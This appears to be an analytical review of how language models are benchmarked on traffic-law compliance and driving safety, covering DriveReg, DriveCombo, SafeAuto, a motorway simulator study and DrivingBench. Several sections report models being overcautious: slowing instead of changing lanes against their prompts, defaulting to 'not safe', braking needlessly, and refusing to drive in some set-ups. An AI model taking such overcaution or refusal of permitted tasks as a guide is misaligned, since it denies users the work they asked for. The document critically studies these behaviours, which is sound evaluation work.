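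The nested rubric is another possible explanation, because a model that misses a violation still gets the safety label right if it calls the action unsafe for any reason.

The seven examples Cai and colleagues published in 2024 lend some support to both explanations. Without the rulebook, GPT-4o called overtaking at an intersection lawful but unsafe. It missed the city's ban, but it may well have recognised a real danger, since another car could turn into the overtaking car's path. GPT-4o gave the same answer about driving briefly on the shoulder, where the published description includes nothing dangerous. It got credit for safety both times.

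Across the seven examples, GPT-4o got two compliance labels and five safety labels right. But it answered "not safe" six times, and a program that always gave this answer would have got four right. Both of its safety mistakes were to label a manoeuvre unsafe (the school-bus and left-on-red examples) when it was lawful and safe according to the answer key. This looks more like general caution than an ability to recognise danger. However, Cai and colleagues selected these examples from 76 judgements, so they may not be typical.

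The hard scenarios give better evidence. With the rules in the prompt, all five models scored 3 to 9 points lower on safety than on compliance. DriveReg scored 99% on compliance and 94% on safety, so it got compliance right and safety wrong in at least 5% of its judgements. It was instructed to call every unlawful action unsafe. If it followed that instruction, all of those mistakes were about lawful actions, where it either missed a guideline or applied one incorrectly. Lawful actions are also the only ones for which the nested safety label adds anything to the compliance label.

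GPT-4o's higher safety scores don't establish that it is good at noticing obvious dangers, though it may be. Anyone with the dataset could run a better test by scoring safety on the lawful actions alone. Even then, the result would show how well a model applies advice from driver's manuals rather than how well it judges risk.

The differences between cities are also uncertain. If the real scenes are split evenly, each city has about 47 scenes and perhaps 140 actions, so a gain of one percentage point in Boston is only one or two actions.

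### The comparison with Agent-Driver

Cai and colleagues also compared DriveReg with the older planning system Agent-Driver on the real Boston scenes. With one of its approved actions picked at random, DriveReg scored 98% on compliance and 97% on safety. Agent-Driver's high-level plans scored 91% and 86%.

Under a nested rubric, every safe choice is also lawful, so these figures are enough to work out the full breakdown:

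| Chosen action | Agent-Driver | DriveReg |
|---|---|---|
| lawful and within the guidelines | 86% | 97% |
| lawful but against a guideline | 5% | 1% |
| unlawful | 9% | 2% |

The main difference is that Agent-Driver broke the law more often than DriveReg. That isn't surprising, because DriveReg was given Boston's rules and chose from a short list of actions written by its own designers. Agent-Driver doesn't produce labels or pick from that list, so someone had to match its plans to the labelled actions, and the paper doesn't explain how. With about 47 scenes, DriveReg's lead is roughly three scenes on compliance and five on safety.

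A comparison with GPT-4o choosing from the same list without the rules would show more clearly what the rulebook adds. Cai and colleagues ran this comparison in 2024 on 30 written scenarios. GPT-4o chose correctly in 76% of them, and the full system in all of them. But the researchers had found the scenarios by going through Boston's regulations and driver's manual, which DriveReg also searches, so those documents would nearly always contain the relevant rule. Neither version of the paper reports how a program that always slows down would have scored.

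### DriveReg on the road

DriveReg has also run in a real car, first around the UCLA campus and later, according to the conference paper, in urban traffic in Los Angeles. A human drove while the system analysed the camera images and labelled the possible actions. Cai and colleagues report that it reliably found the relevant rules and made safe, compliant decisions. Their two examples are a pedestrian crossing while the light was green and a junction with a "No Turn on Red" sign.

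The test shows that the system can work with live camera images. It provides little evidence of accuracy, because the paper doesn't report how many decisions the system made or how many were wrong. The test also wasn't closed-loop, because the human's driving determined every new situation, so DriveReg never had to recover from its own bad decisions. For example, if it had approved a turn too early, the driver would have waited.

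The conference paper reports response times of about 2 seconds with a detailed explanation and about 1 second with labels only. A car doing 50 km/h travels 28 metres in 2 seconds and 14 metres in 1 second. These times appear to cover only the final reasoning step. If so, describing the images and searching the rulebook would take additional time. A second is probably fast enough for choosing a lane before a junction. To brake for a pedestrian who steps out 15 metres ahead, the car needs a faster system that doesn't wait for the language model.

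The paper also gives no separate accuracy for the short answers. Reasoning step by step can improve a model's answers, so the 99% and 94% from the written scenarios may not apply to the faster version.

### Several rules at once

Ma and colleagues found that accuracy on DriveCombo's multiple-choice questions fell steadily from questions about single rules to questions about conflicting rules, as the next table shows. The last column gives the score of Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, after fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) and with retrieved rules and step-by-step reasoning.

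| Level | GPT-5 pro, images | GPT-5 pro, text only | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: a single rule | 87% | 89% | 72% | 90% |
| 2: rules about fixed conditions, such as signs | 84% | 87% | 67% | 90% |
| 3: rules about other road users | 72% | 78% | 64% | 84% |
| 4: one rule of each kind | 70% | 76% | 55% | 79% |
| 5: rules that conflict | 44% | 47% | 35% | 60% |

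Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%. On single rules, GPT-5 pro's score was about 83% of the way from 25% to a perfect score, but on conflicts it was only 26% of the way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost the same on conflicts, with raw scores of 44% and 43%, and the smallest models did no better than chance.

Misreading the images explains little of the models' errors on conflicts between rules. Replacing the images with a written description raised GPT-5 pro's accuracy on conflicts by only 3 points. Lack of access to the rules also explains little. For Qwen3-VL-8B, step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy on conflicts from 35% to 37%, and adding retrieved rules raised it to 41%. In DriveReg, by contrast, retrieved rules fixed most of the compliance errors. The difference makes sense, because a model that has retrieved two conflicting rules still has to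 decide which one takes priority.

Fine-tuning had a much larger effect, raising the score from 41% to 60%. But the training questions have the same kind of answer key as the test, so the model may have learned Ma and colleagues' priority order rather than how the law resolves conflicts. That order is partly the researchers' own, and in Britain it can favour an illegal action, so a model that knows British law well could lose marks for applying it.

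The answer key still can't account for most of the failures, because the human drivers agreed with it on about 90% of the conflicts even on the least favourable reading of their scores. GPT-5 pro's score of 44% is therefore good evidence of a real weakness in that model, but weaker evidence that it would have broken the law in the other 56% of scenes.

Questions also get harder with more rules, even when the rules don't conflict. Ma and colleagues found that accuracy fell by more than 20 points, even for GPT-5 pro, when a scene had four or five rules instead of two.

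*Passing the Driving Knowledge Test*, an older paper by Wei, Liu and Ohn-Bar, found a similar contrast between knowing a rule and applying it. It used simulated images to ask about traffic signs and about who goes first at an intersection. GPT-4o identified 94% to 95% of the signs but answered only 51% to 60% of the intersection questions correctly. In one question, three cars arrive at the same time, two of them turning left, and the model has to say in what order they should go. After fine-tuning, a model with only 2 billion parameters scored 74% to 87% on the intersection questions, so the task isn't beyond small models.

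Ma and colleagues also tested whether learning traffic rules improves planning. They fine-tuned two models on DriveCombo and had them predict trajectories for real scenes. The paper reports that the average distance from the human driver's path fell by 17.3%, but the errors it lists for one, two and three seconds ahead imply a reduction of only 13% to 14%. This distance measures similarity to a human driver, not compliance or safety.

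### Avoiding collisions by driving slowly

*Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a closed-loop test of two small language models in a motorway simulator. At each step, each model received the car's speed and the time to collision in its own lane and the lanes on either side, then chose to move left, move right, speed up, slow down or do nothing.

For comparison, the researchers trained a small driving program without a language model, using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards. The table gives the share of 100 runs without a collision and the average speed, derived from the paper's speed score.

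| Road | Gemma3-12B | Qwen3-14B | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 91%, 20.7 m/s | 87%, 22.3 m/s | 89%, 26.8 m/s |
| Motorway, faster simulation | 94%, 20.5 m/s | 72%, 22.6 m/s | 79%, 26.4 m/s |
| Merging | 75%, 21.4 m/s | 31%, 25.6 m/s | 73%, 27.4 m/s |

Gemma avoided collisions about as well as the trained program or better, but only by driving at close to 20 metres per second, the bottom of the range that the score measures. It never changed lanes, and Qwen almost never did. The simulator rewards this behaviour because the other cars pull ahead and leave a slow car with an empty road. On a real motorway, faster traffic would keep coming up from behind.

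The models also didn't follow some of the instructions in their prompt. They were supposed to aim for about 30 metres per second when it was safe, and to prefer another lane if the time to collision was under 2 seconds in their own lane and over 3 in the other. In one example, the time to collision was 1 second in their own lane and 4 seconds in the right-hand lane, but both models slowed down instead of changing lanes.

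Anvar and colleagues conclude that language models have a conservative bias despite being told to drive efficiently. But the models were also told to put safety first and that slowing down was acceptable when unsure, and the prompt ended with a request for the "safest and most reasonable" action. Some of the caution may therefore come from following instructions. Qwen also wasn't always cautious. When merging, it drove faster than on the motorway and crashed in 69 of 100 runs.

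The researchers then used the language models' scores for each action as part of the reward for training a driving program. When the language model's score and the simulator's reward were weighted equally, the program trained with Gemma's scores drove slowly on the motorway and avoided a collision in 99% of runs, while the one trained with Qwen's drove fast and avoided a collision in only 57%. Over-caution therefore depends on the model and the set-up, and larger models may behave differently.

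The study doesn't measure compliance. A test that counts only collisions can't distinguish a careful driver from one who holds up traffic. Adding a compliance score wouldn't necessarily help, because driving slowly is often lawful. Test designers also need to measure how much progress the car makes.

### Fewer violations on recorded drives

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeAuto*, measured how often the actions that a model proposed broke traffic rules. They used recorded drives from two datasets, BDD-X and DriveLM, so this wasn't a closed-loop test. Starting with a fine-tuned video model, they added three improvements in turn:

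| System | Violations, BDD-X | Violations, DriveLM |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned video model | 11.64% | 1.03% |
| + training that penalises near misses in numbers less | 8.44% | 1.46% |
| + descriptions of similar past drives | 5.90% | 1.03% |
| + a check against traffic rules | 4.50% | 0.75% |

On BDD-X, the violation rate fell by more than half. About four fifths of that reduction came from training and past examples, before the final step and without any check of the proposed action against a traffic rule. Adding past drives raised the share of actions that matched the human driver's from 62% to 91%, but lowered the violation rate by only 2.5 points. On DriveLM, which has 685 test cases, violations fell overall by about two cases, from seven to five.

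The final check uses a Markov logic network, a set of logical rules weighted by how strongly each one counts. Zhang and colleagues based the traffic rules on California's driver handbook. The program combines these rules with what it detects in the scene and the language model's proposal, then calculates the most probable action. If this contradicts the proposal, the language model has to answer again. Because the rules have weights, strong evidence for another action can outweigh them, so the check reduces violations but doesn't rule them out.

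Some of the rules are also too lenient. For BDD-X, the red-light rule forbids accelerating and passing on the left, but not keeping the same speed. For DriveLM, it forbids only driving "fast". A car could go through a red light at normal speed without breaking either rule. If the violation rates count breaches of these rules, they miss such cases, and the true rates are higher than those in the table.

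Despite SafeAuto's name, these figures measure compliance, not safety. A proposed action that obeyed every rule but hit a cyclist would not count as a violation.

### A high average that hid a complete failure

A November 2026 study shows how badly an overall compliance score can mislead. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues trained a small model to control a simulated car by copying an automated expert. They then checked the actions it proposed for about 3,600 images against three rules based on the British Highway Code, covering speed, following distance and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

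The model passed 92.9% of the checks overall, but it never slowed down in scenes where it had to do so for a pedestrian. Such scenes are rare in the test. They make up at most 7.1% of the checks, since that is the share the model failed. Anyone who saw only the overall score might therefore have thought the model drove fairly well.

Dagda and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding actions that obeyed the rules and penalising actions that differed from the expert's. With the best of three training methods, the model slowed down in every scene that required it, and the overall pass rate rose to 97.6%. The other two methods scored about 86% to 90% in the pedestrian scenes. The model's score for keeping a safe distance rose by only a few points with any method, probably because the right gap keeps changing with the traffic.

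The researchers say that a model reliably learns when to give way from explicit rules, but not from copying an expert. But the original model controlled its speed poorly in general. Its throttle setting was off by an average of 47%, apparently of the full range, compared with 19% after the further training. Poor throttle control may partly explain why the original model failed to slow down for pedestrians.

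An experiment that could have settled this is hard to interpret. When the researchers left the rule on giving way out of the reward, the model broke it 6.1% of the time, but the paper doesn't state whether this is a share of the scenes where the rule applied or of all the test images. In the first case, the model had mostly learned to give way without being rewarded for it. In the second, it may have failed in nearly every scene where the rule applied.

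Better compliance also came with more braking. When driving straight ahead, the model trained with the best method braked in 38.7% of cases and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 30% and 10% for the other two methods. The reward has no term for making progress, so nothing except similarity to the expert discourages unnecessary braking. The test wasn't closed-loop, so it can't show whether the extra braking would hold up traffic. Dagda and colleagues leave that to future work.

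The scores also depend on another model that reads the images. For example, compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%, but the researchers describe collecting data only in clear and rainy weather. The "icy" roads may therefore be wet roads that the image-reading model misidentified. If so, the driving model learned to slow down more than the rule required.

Finally, some of what the study counts as compliance is safety in the sense used here. The paper describes the Highway Code's rule on adapting speed as advice, and the researchers chose the numerical limits for speed and distance themselves. Under DriveReg, a breach of such advice would count as unsafe but lawful.

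### What is known about newer models

All these compliance and safety scores come from models released before mid-2026. DriveReg's results are for GPT-4o and models of a similar age. On DriveCombo, GPT-5 pro scored highest among the models tested without fine-tuning, and the fine-tuned models that beat it were small open models of a similar age. Even the November 2026 study used a small model from an earlier generation. Newer models may do much better, especially on rule conflicts, where GPT-5 pro had the most room to improve.

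*DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four newer models in a real car: GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Grok 4.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. Each had to drive a Toyota Corolla at low speed around a course of cones in a car park, using camera images to set the steering and speed directly. The test was closed-loop, and it was demanding because the car could keep moving while the model was processing. Each model had up to three attempts. Only GPT-6 Astra finished the course, on its second attempt, and no other attempt got past halfway.

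The course tests control more than judgement, and it has no list of actions labelled for compliance and safety. A model that fails to steer around cones at low speed might still know which driver has to yield at a junction, and a model that steers well might not know.

Ramabadran and colleagues also found that the task description and the format of the car's information together determined whether models would drive or refuse. Anyone who runs DriveReg or DriveCombo on newer models should therefore report refusals separately. Otherwise, a model that declines to choose an action could appear not to know the law.
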